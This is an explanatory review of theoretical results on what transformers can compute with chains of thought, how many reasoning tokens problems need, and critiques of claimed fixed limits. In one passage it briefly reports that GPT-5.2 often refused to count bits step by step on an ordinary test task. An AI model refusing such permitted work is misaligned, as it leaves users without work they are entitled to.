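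With polynomially many tokens, Li and colleagues get the class P/poly, which is larger than P. It contains every problem that circuits of polynomial size can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length and no requirement that anyone could find these circuits, so it includes some problems that no computer program can solve. This is a reason for caution in applying the theorem to language models, because the extra power comes from supplying a new transformer for each input length. The positional encodings, the vectors that mark each token's position, have to be tailored to the problem, and the number of parameters grows slightly faster than the computation.

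Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which a shallow circuit can do. A single layer was enough for its simplest case, parity. The other three were combining permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a circuit, all of which are probably serial. Without a chain of thought, the models needed many layers for these three tasks or failed. With a chain of thought, they succeeded once they had more than a few layers. The results fit the theory well, but small models trained on a large amount of artificial data for one task are very different from a general-purpose language model.

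The assumption of hard attention took longer to remove. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax attention. In the proof, the transformer imitates a counter machine instead of a Turing machine, because locating a Turing machine's head requires sharply focused attention, while softmax attention is good at counting. A counter machine has no tape, only a few whole numbers that it can increase, decrease and compare with zero.

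To check whether a text contains an even number of a's, for instance, the model keeps writing a token that means "subtract two" as long as the number of a's exceeds twice the number of these tokens. With six a's, it writes the token three times, reaches zero and accepts the text. With seven, it goes from one to minus one and rejects the text. The model doesn't have to store the counter's value, because it can recount the a's and the tokens at every step.

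Jiang and colleagues settled what is computable with softmax attention, but their method needs chains of thought far too long to use. Before it can start on an arbitrary text, the model has to turn the text into numbers by writing filler tokens until the total length, in binary, spells out the text. An input of 20 letters from a two-letter alphabet would take more than two million tokens. The construction also multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the length and includes units that switch abruptly from 0 to 1, neither of which is standard.

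Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, get much closer to a usable model. They keep almost every internal value at −1, 0 or 1, so the network can remove small errors from rounding and softmax before they add up. The chain periodically records the head's position in binary, and the model finds the current position by counting the moves since then. It then finds the last visit to a cell by binary search, halving the remaining candidates in each layer. The chain again needs only about one token per step. According to the paper, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in real models, is precise enough for up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

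The model has to grow to handle longer computations, but the growth is modest. Its depth and the length of its vectors increase with the logarithm of the longest computation, and its number of parameters increases with the cube of that logarithm. Going from a million steps to a trillion, a millionfold increase, doubles the logarithm, so the model needs about twice the depth and eight times the parameters.

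Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether size or precision matters more in practice by training small transformers to solve hard Sudokus with a standard search procedure. Six-layer models trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens did badly on the longer chains. Using eight layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This is only one task, but the result suggests that the need for ever more precision in the earlier proofs is a poor guide to what real models lack.

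### Can one model do it at every length?

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, address whether the model itself has to change as problems get longer. They keep both the number of parameters and the bits in each parameter constant, and treat the context window as a queue, in which a new token joins at one end and the oldest drops out at the other. The window holds the current contents of a Turing machine's tape. Each new token depends only on the oldest token in the window and the newest, so one layer with a single attention head is enough.

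With a window of length s, such a transformer solves exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about s cells of tape, as long as s is at least the length of the input. The window only has to grow with the memory that a problem needs, not with the number of steps. The chain can have more tokens than the Turing machine has steps, because the model may have to go around the whole tape for a single step. A computation with 1,000 cells and a million steps needs a window of about a thousand tokens, but a chain of up to about a billion.

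Li and Wang conclude that their transformer could run Levin's universal search. This procedure, from 1973, solves any search problem, such as finding a proof, as fast as the best possible algorithm, apart from a constant factor. One small fixed set of parameters is therefore enough, in principle, for a general problem-solver. But the constant factor can be astronomical in practice, because the procedure has to try programs until it finds a good one.

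The table shows what each proof requires for a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s cells. Most of the entries come from a comparison by Brösamle and Eckstein. All five proofs also require a long enough window.

| Proof | Attention | What grows with the problem | Length of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | bits per number, as log t | about t |
| Li and colleagues | softmax | vector length, as log t; parameters, slightly faster than t | about t log t |
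| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | bits per number, in proportion to t | exponential in t |
| Li and Wang | hard | positional encoding | about t × s |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | depth and vector length, as log t; bits, as log log t | about t |

For each idealisation of attention and precision, at least one later proof does without it, but no proof does without all of them. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that such results describe a family of models, with a larger context window or higher precision for longer problems, while a company deploys a single fixed model. They accept the theorems as statements about the resources a problem needs, but not as proof that any deployed model is Turing-complete. They are right about the definition, since a Turing-complete system has to accept inputs of any length, but how much a finite window matters for problems of realistic size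 depends partly on the software around the model.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, however long its chain of thought, so something besides the chain of thought has to grow. With a fixed number of digits, the widely used rotary positional encoding eventually repeats itself, and some attention weights get so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The theorem is compatible with Li and Wang's result because Li and Wang change the positional encoding whenever they lengthen the window, so that the model can always recognise the oldest token. Qiao and colleagues assume that even the positional encoding stays fixed.

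All the positive results also assume that a mathematician sets the parameters by hand, and none of this work removes that assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their construction doesn't imply that a model can learn to use its chain effectively. Jiang and colleagues come closest to removing the assumption. They prove that an idealised learner that favours simple transformers would find parameters that work at every length once it had seen all inputs up to some sufficient length. But developers train real models by gradient descent, and nobody has a comparable guarantee for that method.

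## The view that the limit is a price in reasoning tokens

Chains of polynomial length let a transformer solve every problem in P, but that result doesn't establish how short the chains could be. One token per step of a Turing machine is enough, but far fewer might be enough too, because each pass does a lot of work in parallel. For example, a Turing machine has to read all n bits of a list to check that it contains only ones, while a transformer can do it in one pass with a single attention head that detects any zero.

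Some researchers think that chain-of-thought reasoning is limited by the number of tokens it needs. In their view, the chain makes hard problems solvable, but solving them still takes many tokens. To show this for a particular problem, they have to prove that no way of reasoning in text can solve it with a short chain.

### Limiting the information behind each token

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) gives proofs of this kind for a simplified language model called a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. A BAPO can do any amount of computation for each token. Its only limit is how much information can reach the place where it computes the next token.

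To define it, they cut the input at some point into a prefix and a suffix. Three functions then produce the answer:

- The prefix oracle sees only the prefix and sends a message of *a* bits.
- The attention function sees the suffix and uses it to score every token in the prefix. The *b* tokens with the highest scores are sent along too, with their positions.
- The suffix oracle sees the message, those *b* tokens, the whole suffix and the location of the cut, and gives the answer.

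The answer must be correct wherever the input is split. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise. The message represents what a transformer has computed about the earlier text before it processes the rest, and the *b* tokens represent what later positions retrieve through attention.

Parity is BAPO-easy, because the prefix oracle can send the parity of its part in one bit. Majority, which asks whether a list has more ones than zeros, is BAPO-hard. If a list of a million bits is split in the middle, the suffix oracle needs the number of ones in the first half, which takes about 19 bits, and longer lists take more.

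With a chain of thought, a BAPO with the same *a* and *b* produces the tokens one at a time, reading the problem and all earlier tokens each time. Tomlinson and colleagues define a problem's token complexity as the number of chain tokens that the best such system needs on its worst input of length *n*.

### Three problems that need long chains

They prove that token complexity grows at least in proportion to the size of the input for majority, triplet matching and graph reachability. Triplet matching asks whether any two numbers in a list, plus the last number, add up to a multiple of some modulus. Graph reachability is the one-way streets problem from the previous section.

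The proof for majority describes how an adversary could defeat any system with a short chain. Suppose *a* is 3 and *b* is 5. At each step the system looks up five tokens in the prefix, so the adversary finds the positions that would score highest and puts the same decoys there in every input. A short chain involves few lookups, which leaves other positions free. The adversary uses these to make nine prefixes, each with a different number of ones.

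A three-bit message has only eight possible values, so two of the nine prefixes produce the same message. For those two prefixes, the suffix oracle gets the same message, decoys and suffix, so it writes the same first token and, for the same reason, the same later tokens, including the answer. But the adversary can choose a suffix that gives only one of the two lists a majority of ones, so the system gets one of them wrong.

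The decoys have to work for every possible message and suffix, so the proof needs many of them. With these values of *a* and *b*, it rules out only chains with less than about one token per 1,280 bits of input. It therefore shows how the chain must grow as the input gets longer, but not how long the chain must be for a list of a hundred bits.

Tomlinson and colleagues also constructed chains that solve each problem:

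| Problem | Chain grows at least as | Their method needs | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of n bits | n | n log n | a running count of the ones, in binary |
| Triplet matching with n numbers | n | n | the partner that each number needs, and whether it is in the list |
| Reachability with n places and m streets | m | n² | the status of every place, again after each new visit |

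For example, in triplet matching with modulus 51 and last number 40, a 7 needs a 4 to make 51. The extra factor of log n for majority hardly matters in practice, since a real model can write a count of several hundred as one token. For reachability, the two figures are the same if most pairs of places have a street between them. Nobody knows whether sparser networks need as many as n² tokens.

For some BAPO-hard problems, a chain of thought shorter than the input is enough. If each entry in a list points to another entry, following these pointers for 20 hops takes 20 tokens, even in a list of a million entries.

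The original BAPO model can't give a lower bound much above n tokens for any yes-or-no question, because n tokens are enough to copy out the whole input. Wherever the cut falls, one of the two oracles then has a complete copy and unlimited power to solve it. For their constructions, Tomlinson and colleagues used a stricter version that prevents this. It is an open question whether any problem in that version needs a chain that grows faster than linearly with n.

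The main weakness of these bounds is that they assume *a* and *b* stay constant. A transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of n can solve majority without any chain of thought, because attention can average the bits and a feed-forward network can compare the average with one half. The bounds apply to real models only if those models can use much less of their internal information than the mathematics allows, which has to be tested by experiment.

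### What happened when models got fewer tokens

Tomlinson and colleagues gave the three problems to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and to Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Problem size n ranged from 5 to 101. Without reasoning, or with the smallest reasoning budget Gemini allows, accuracy quickly fell to chance as n grew. At every other reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 got nearly everything right, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to n. At the largest size, Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and triplet matching, but still got only about three quarters of the majority problems right.

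GPT-5.2 was then tested with its internal reasoning turned off and told to reason in its visible answer, using exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while with 200 words the model was almost always right even at the largest problem size. On the majority task, the model often refused to count bits one by one, so those results are weak evidence about the effect of the word budget.

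On BAPO-easy tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, the models did well without reasoning and often used no more tokens on longer lists. This contrast is the best evidence that BAPO captures something about real models. But problems of up to about a hundred items are too small to distinguish growth like n from growth like n log n, and 200 words is far more than the proofs require at that size.

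### The same result for hard attention

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different simplified model, in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position but the vectors can carry any amount of information. The paper proves that parity, multiplication, finding a median and reachability all need chains at least proportional in length to the input.

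It may seem obvious that parity needs a long chain, since every bit matters and a head reads only one. But every bit also matters when a model checks for a zero, and one head can do that, because the whole input determines where the head looks. The proof for parity therefore has to show that the heads can be distracted:

1. Someone fixes the values of some input bits so that, before any chain begins, each internal vector depends on at most c of the bits that are still free. Here c is a constant that doesn't grow with the input. Amiri and colleagues prove that this is always possible, and that it can leave a large share of the bits free.
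2. Each chain token comes from L layers with H heads each, and each head reads one position. Fixing at most c × H × L more bits therefore fixes that token.
3. For a chain of t tokens, fixing c × H × L × t bits fixes the whole chain, including the answer. If t grows more slowly than the input, some bits are still free on long enough inputs.
4. Flipping one of those free bits changes the parity but not the answer, so the model is wrong on one of the two inputs.

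They use the same method to show that any problem a finite automaton can solve needs either no chain or one that grows at least as fast as the input. Chains for the A5 word problem, which take about one token per instruction, can therefore be shortened only by a constant factor in this model.

Their construction for multiplication comes within a logarithmic factor of the linear bound. In principle, then, a model can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers without writing out the million single-digit products of the schoolbook method.

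The hard-attention bound for parity doesn't apply to softmax attention, since softmax transformers can, in theory, compute parity in a single pass. Amiri and colleagues reply that training rarely finds those solutions for long inputs. That may well be true, but the claim is then about learning. The two simplified models also give different results for parity, which a BAPO can compute with a single bit.

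### Problems that are hard for every computer

An ordinary computer solves all the problems above very quickly. Polynomial chains probably can't solve some other problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, and neither can polynomial-time programs. Mathematicians have proved that some problems require exponential time. One is deciding who can force a win from a given position in chess on an n × n board, with no limit on the length of a game. By contrast, the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that some reasoning models stopped before solving, has a simple method, but the solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so even writing it out takes exponentially many tokens.

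Lower bounds for ordinary computers also give lower bounds on chain length, without any restriction on attention. A Turing machine can simulate a chain of t tokens in about t² + n² steps, so if a problem takes n⁶ steps on every Turing machine, its chain must have at least about n³ tokens. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that such problems exist for every power of n, by a theorem from 1965. But there are almost no proofs that a specific problem in P needs more than about n steps, and a bound of n steps doesn't imply any minimum chain length.

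### Time and money

Suppose a programmer asks whether changing one function in a program could affect another. This is a reachability problem, here with n = 10,000 functions and m = 50,000 calls between them. Suppose also that the model writes 100 tokens per second and costs $15 per million tokens, the launch price of Kimi K3.

A chain with one token per call would have 50,000 tokens, cost 75 cents and take a little over eight minutes. The n² construction would need 100 million tokens, which is 100 times what a million-token context window can hold. It would cost $1,500 and take almost 12 days. A search program on a laptop would answer the same question in well under a second.

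The model would do better to write that program and run it. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest better tool use and new architectures as ways to avoid needing so many tokens. For reasoning that has to stay in text, they note that attention makes the computation at least quadratic when the number of tokens is linear.

Spending more money doesn't shorten the wait much, because each token depends on the one before it. With more chips, a company can run more chains at once but can't greatly speed up a single chain.

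### One long chain or many short ones

Running many chains at once works well when the problem divides into separate parts. A single chain would take about 350 years to try every possible selection from 40 items, at one token per selection and 100 tokens per second. A million chains could share the work and finish in about three hours, but the bill would be the same.

Other problems don't divide like this. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the model gets a randomly ordered list of connections between numbered points. The points form two separate networks of the same shape. The model also gets a starting point and two destinations, one in each network, and has to work out which destination is connected to the starting point.

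Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that one chain of polynomial length can always solve this graph problem. Under an assumption similar to TC0 ≠ NC1, a majority vote among polynomially many chains of constant length is barely more accurate than a coin toss on large graphs. A TC0 circuit can reproduce each short chain, and the vote adds only a majority gate, so the whole procedure stays in TC0.

That theorem covers only chains of constant length. The analysis of longer chains assumes that a model explores a network by looking up the neighbours of one point at a time. If each network is a single path, a model that explores less than about half the path has no information about where it leads. The answer from any chain that short is then a guess, and voting among any number of such chains does no better than guessing.

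Mirtaheri and colleagues' main example is the bridge graph, which has a series of junctions. At each one, two routes lead to the next junction, one twice as long as the other, and nothing at the junction shows which is which. A chain with just enough room for the shortest path succeeds only if it takes the shorter route every time, and with 20 junctions the chance of that is about one in a million. A chain with room for the longer route at every junction can explore until it reaches the end. The paper proves that the number of short chains needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions, even if each chain is somewhat longer than the shortest path.

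They also trained small transformers on bridge graphs with added dead ends. On the largest graphs, models that had learned to search and backtrack found a valid path every time, while models that had seen only shortest paths never did. Three larger open models, each with 32 billion parameters, needed about a thousand tokens to do noticeably better than guessing, and voting became useful only beyond that point. The models used some of those tokens to describe a plan.

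These results show that many short chains can't always replace a long one, but they don't show how often this matters outside such puzzles. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that transformers must explore a network one point at a time. They also found that once chains were long enough, using extra tokens to run more chains worked better than making each chain longer.

### How much of recent progress comes from longer chains

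If reasoning models improved mainly by writing more, then they need the extra tokens every time a user asks a question. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to measure how much of the improvement came from writing more. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model that he assumed it was built from, and plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used. He counted the gap between the older model and this trend, at the same number of tokens, as the gain from using each token better, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer chains.

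| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer chains (percentage points) | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the chains were up to 30 times as long, so they cost up to 30 times as much. Scores rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the length by the same factor.

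The comparison covers one pair of models from one company, at the start of the reasoning era. The split also makes training look less important than it was. As Ord says, reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of a chain 30 times as long, so the gains from longer chains also depended on training.

Epoch AI accepts that much of the gain comes from longer chains but disputes that they will stay expensive. It estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten per year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December, but its tokens cost more, so the price fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models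 trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

More training can also replace some of the tokens. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models trained with a tenth of the compute of others needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, about 14 times the 111,300 the others needed. However, tokens from smaller models are usually cheaper.

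Another objection is that chains may be getting longer because models are taking on bigger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring a model's cost on a task as a fraction of what a person would charge for it. If a task takes a person twice as long and the model twice as many tokens, that fraction stays the same, so progress can continue without making AI less competitive. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but it illustrates the argument with invented data.

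The linear lower bounds are consistent with this argument. A person also takes ten times as long to count the ones in a list that is ten times as long, so a chain that grows in proportion to the problem needn't put a model at a growing disadvantage. The need for more tokens would hold models back relative to people on tasks where the chain grows faster than human effort, but neither the BAPO bounds nor the hard-attention bounds cover such a task.

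## The view that language models and agents have a fixed ceiling

If the limit is the number of tokens a model can use, a harder problem just needs more tokens. Varin Sikka of Stanford University and his father, Vishal Sikka of the AI company Vianai Systems, argue that language models also have a ceiling that extra reasoning doesn't raise. In *Hallucination Stations*, a six-page paper from July 2025, they conclude that models, and agents built on them, cannot carry out tasks above a certain complexity or check whether others have done them correctly.

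### A limit from counting operations

Sikka and Sikka base their argument on the number of operations attention takes, which is about N²·d for N tokens and vectors of length d. They treat this as the model's total computation for a prompt of N tokens, and stress that it doesn't depend on the prompt's content. On their computer, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, ran 109,243,372,873 operations for any prompt of 17 tokens, whether it was about renewable energy or an equation.

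The paper argues that a model can't carry out a task described in a prompt if the task takes more than N²·d steps. The model's answer will be either wrong or right by accident, and the paper calls both hallucinations. It gives three examples.

The first task is to list every string of k tokens that can be made from a set of n tokens. There are nᵏ such strings, so the work grows exponentially with k while the prompt stays short. Sikka and Sikka think a model can't give the correct number of strings, either.

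Their second example is matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, because it computes n² entries and each is a sum of n products. They expect a model to fail once n exceeds the number of tokens in its vocabulary.

The third concerns agents, which are language models that act with little supervision, for example by booking travel or writing software. An agent computes by running a model, so Sikka and Sikka apply the same ceiling to it. They add that a second agent can't check the first one's work, and give the travelling salesperson problem as an example. They say that a checker that doesn't use bounds, heuristics or approximations must compare a route through n cities with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes to confirm that it is the shortest. For 20 cities, there are about 60 quadrillion routes. They consider software an especially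 important case because people use language models both to write programs and to verify them.

### The time hierarchy theorem

Sikka and Sikka rely on a result from 1965 to turn the examples into a theorem. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. For instance, there are yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in about n³ steps but that no program can answer in about n².

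The proof constructs such a question. Call a program self-approving if it outputs "yes" within n³ steps when its input is its own text, where n is the length of that text. Anyone can find out whether a program is self-approving by running it for n³ steps. (Counting the steps makes this slightly slower, by a factor that grows like log n.)

Suppose someone had a shortcut, a program that always gave the right answer in about n² steps. They could use it to write a contrary program, which runs the shortcut on any text it receives and outputs the opposite. If the shortcut labels the contrary program "self-approving", the contrary program outputs "no" on its own text, so the label is wrong. If the shortcut labels it "not self-approving", the contrary program outputs "yes" on its own text, well within n³ steps if its text is long enough, so the label is wrong again. So the shortcut can't exist.

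Sikka and Sikka take N²·d as the most that a model can do with a prompt of N tokens and conclude that some tasks must exceed this limit. According to their theorem, if the prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N, a model or agent "will unavoidably hallucinate".

They don't think reasoning models escape this limit, though they call this an intuition and leave a rigorous analysis for later. They give two reasons. First, every step in a chain of thought is still a calculation of the same limited kind, and a single step may need more than that. Second, reasoning budgets are far too small for many complex tasks. They also cite an Apple study in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi.

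The paper got little attention until WIRED featured it in January 2026. Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* quotes Vishal Sikka telling the magazine, "There is no way they can be reliable." Sikka also agreed that people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants. But he said developers can build components around a language model that overcome its limits, a much weaker position than the headline suggests. Landymore also reports the industry's reply that outside checks can filter out a model's errors. OpenAI researchers accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, but deny that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can decline to answer when uncertain.

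### One pass and a whole answer

In a programming forum thread about *Hallucination Stations*, hwayne objected that the paper's proof confuses the work done to produce one token with the work done to produce a whole answer. By the same reasoning, a processor that does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle could never sort a list.

This objection is correct, and it defeats the theorem as stated, because the number of passes can grow with the task. Sikka and Sikka's first reason for doubting reasoning models also fails, because a model can split a step that is too hard for one pass into smaller steps. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, for example, each token records one step of a Turing machine.

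For a model with a chain of thought, the time hierarchy theorem implies a minimum chain length instead of a ceiling. The simulation bound from the previous section implies that a question that takes n³ steps, like the one about self-approving programs, needs a chain that grows at least about as fast as n^1.5. A chain that grows as n³ is enough. For n = 1,000, these rates give about 32,000 tokens and a billion tokens, respectively.

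The formula N²·d is also a poor estimate of the work in a pass. Llama-3.2-3B's vectors have 3,072 numbers, so for 17 tokens the formula gives fewer than 900,000 operations, while Sikka and Sikka measured 109 billion. Nearly all the difference comes from the usual two operations per parameter per token, since 2 × 3.2 billion × 17 is about 109 billion. They left these operations out of the formula because they grow only in proportion to N.

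When it is included, the model does more than n³ operations to read a prompt of n tokens, as long as the prompt is shorter than about 200,000 tokens. The model's context window holds 128,000 tokens, so this is true of every prompt it can read. A single pass is limited by how few of those operations can follow one another, which is the subject of the TC0 bound.

### The examples again

Matrix multiplication fails as an example even by the paper's own formula. Two n × n matrices take at least 2n² tokens, one for each entry, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is always more than n³. For two 100 × 100 matrices, N is at least 20,000 and N² is at least 400 million, while the schoolbook method needs only a million multiplications.

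The condition about vocabulary size doesn't help the argument. Llama-3.2-3B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a matrix with that many rows and columns has 16 billion entries, too many for any current context window. Multiplying matrices also doesn't require n³ steps, since Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems need n³ steps, but it doesn't show that any particular everyday task is one of them.

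Listing all the strings is slow for any machine because the list is so long, but counting them is simple arithmetic. There are nᵏ strings, so a model can work out that a set of two tokens gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings of ten tokens without listing any of them. Sikka and Sikka would apparently class that correct answer as an accident, and so as a hallucination. Their claim is very hard to test if correct answers can't count as evidence against it.

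The travelling salesperson problem is a better example, because every known method for proving a route shortest takes exponential time in the worst case. But it needs far fewer than 60 quadrillion comparisons. A method from 1962 finds the shortest route exactly by finding the best path through every small group of cities and then building up to larger groups. It takes about n²·2ⁿ steps, or 420 million for 20 cities, which a laptop can do in seconds. A model that wrote one token per step would cost $6,300 to run at Kimi K3's launch price, and its chain would be 420 times as long as a million-token context window. This is a serious practical obstacle, but it doesn't follow from the time hierarchy theorem.

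### Checking another agent's work

Sikka and Sikka assume that checking an answer generally takes at least as much work as finding it. As hwayne points out, a problem can take exponential time to solve but only polynomial time to check. If one agent says it has found a route of under 1,000 kilometres through 20 cities, another can check this by adding up 20 distances. hwayne's point answers the general claim but not the travelling salesperson example, where the checker has to confirm that no shorter route exists.

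Even matrix multiplication is easier to check than to do. Suppose an agent claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The checker can use a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. It picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. Each of these three products takes n² multiplications, compared with n³ for computing AB by the schoolbook method. If C is wrong, the check fails for at least half of the possible columns, so ten rounds miss the error less than once in a thousand times. For 100 × 100 matrices, ten rounds take 300,000 multiplications instead of a million.

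Mathematical proofs are also usually much easier to check than to find. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), algorithms can in some cases formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with little human help.

Sikka and Sikka also grant that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities" than one. This is hard to reconcile with their doubts about reasoning models. If ten models that pass text to each other can exceed the ceiling, one model should be able to exceed it by running ten times and reading its own earlier output, which is how a chain of thought works.

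### What remains of the ceiling

The argument does hold for answers that a model gives in a single pass. A Turing machine can simulate one pass in roughly n² steps for an input of length n, so by the time hierarchy theorem, no fixed transformer can correctly identify self-approving programs of every length in a single pass. Unlike the claim that the A5 word problem is out of reach, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

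A fixed token budget also limits the total computation a model can do. Llama-3.2-3B can do about 3.6 quadrillion operations before its context window is full, so it can't compare 60 quadrillion routes one by one. Sikka and Sikka's second reason for doubting reasoning models is of this kind, and it holds for any particular budget. A larger budget raises the limit, and a better method may solve the problem without reaching it.

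Some problems would remain unsolvable with any amount of computation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to undecidable problems, which no program can solve for every input. The best known is determining whether a given program will ever stop. The paper concludes that language models must fail on infinitely many such questions, and that this also affects practical tasks, such as checking whether a loop terminates. But all other software has the same limitation. The paper also says that these problems force a model to hallucinate, which doesn't follow if the model can say it doesn't know.

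Worst-case complexity is a poor predictor of which tasks are hard for models in practice. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, gave five open-weight models twelve standard problems on lists of 10 to 100 items, without tools. They ranked the problems by worst-case complexity and by how many tokens each model used. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree and around 0 if they are unrelated, was between 0.008 and 0.213.

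For lists of 80 numbers, one of the models needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting than on subset sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given target. Sorting n numbers takes about n log n steps, while no polynomial-time method is known for subset sum. Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting is harder for the models because one mistake can make a long answer wrong, while subset sum often doesn't require a full search. The results show that a model can succeed at a task even if its worst cases are hard. They don't contradict any theorem, since the generated lists may be much easier than the worst ones.

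### The record of earlier limits

Many people distrust any claim of a hard limit on language models because earlier claims have proved wrong. Carlini (2025), a computer security researcher, gives an example of his own in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, which he wrote a week before joining Anthropic. Around 2021, he was fairly sure that training a model to predict the next token could never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He compares such beliefs to the claim that nobody can reach the moon by building taller towers. Physical laws explain why towers don't work, he says, but there is no such law for language models.

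Carlini lists four proposed limits and considers three of them already partly refuted. One is that models can't learn from a few examples, but OpenAI's o3 solved visual puzzles from fewer than four examples each. Another is that models can't outperform their training data, but models trained on games between weak chess players learned to play better than those players. The third is that models can't reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead, but chain of thought lets them do so.

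Carlini thought the fourth limit, that models can't generate new knowledge, was the most likely to last. But by April 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, mathematicians were using AI to discover and prove new results. Later that year, AI systems settled several famous open questions.

Quanta Magazine (January 2025) reported that transformers have "hard mathematical bounds" on multi-step problems, and that ways of pushing past them increasingly looked like short-term fixes. The bounds on a single pass are still valid, but the forecast drawn from them has failed, because leading models now routinely avoid them by writing out the steps.

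Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of neural networks, thinks his criticisms have held up. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he traces one argument through his work from 1998 to 2022: neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. This is a claim about what models learn, so it could be true even if a chain of thought lets a transformer solve any problem in P. It is also harder to refute than a claim that models will never do some specific thing, because "tend to" allows for exceptions.

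The record is a good reason to be sceptical when someone infers from a current failure that models will never succeed, but it is a biased sample. One success refutes a claim that models will never do something, while no amount of waiting can confirm it, so nearly all the settled claims are ones that failed. Optimists have made bad predictions too. Carlini quotes Marvin Minsky's 1970s prediction that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away.

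The record also can't refute a proof. Anyone who doubts a theorem about language models has to find a mistake in it or show that its assumptions don't fit the way people use the models. Carlini still believes that something fundamental will stop models from improving exponentially, but admits that he has no idea what it will be.

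## The view that written reasoning carries too little information

Some researchers accept that a chain of thought can be as long as a problem requires, but think that text carries too little information per step. *AI 2027* contains a well-known version of this argument. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6, bits. The vector from which the model computes that token holds thousands of numbers, and each number typically takes 16 bits, about as much as the whole token. A model that passed the vector forward could therefore transmit over 1,000 times as much information per step. For a GPT-3-class model, whose vectors have 12,288 numbers, the ratio is almost 12,000.

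Kokotajlo and colleagues compare today's models to a person with short-term memory loss, who has to keep writing notes to know what is going on. They use the name "neuralese" for the alternative, in which a model passes its internal vectors forward instead of written tokens. Most researchers call it latent reasoning. In their scenario, developers get it to work well enough to adopt by April 2027.

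### What the cache keeps and what gets lost

The figure of 16.6 bits leaves out the key-value cache. When a GPT-3-class model starts on a new token, it can read about 2.4 million stored numbers from the previous position alone, 192 times as many as the final vector contains.

But the cache doesn't let late layers pass results back to early ones, and as Wang, Cai and colleagues note in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026), the top layer's output never enters the cache.

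Suppose a 96-layer model works out in layer 90 that a variable equals 7. At the next token, only layers 91 to 96 can read this result from the cache. If the next step takes 30 layers, those six aren't enough, and the model has to either write down the 7 so that the next pass can start from it or work it out again.

The 16.6-bit limit therefore applies only to the route from late layers to the early layers of the next pass. Many intermediate results are small enough for that route. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine, for example, never has to pass on more information than one token can hold, so the narrow route doesn't limit expressivity. It can make chains longer, since spelling out every bit of a GPT-3-class vector would take almost 12,000 tokens. It may also make some ways of reasoning harder to learn.

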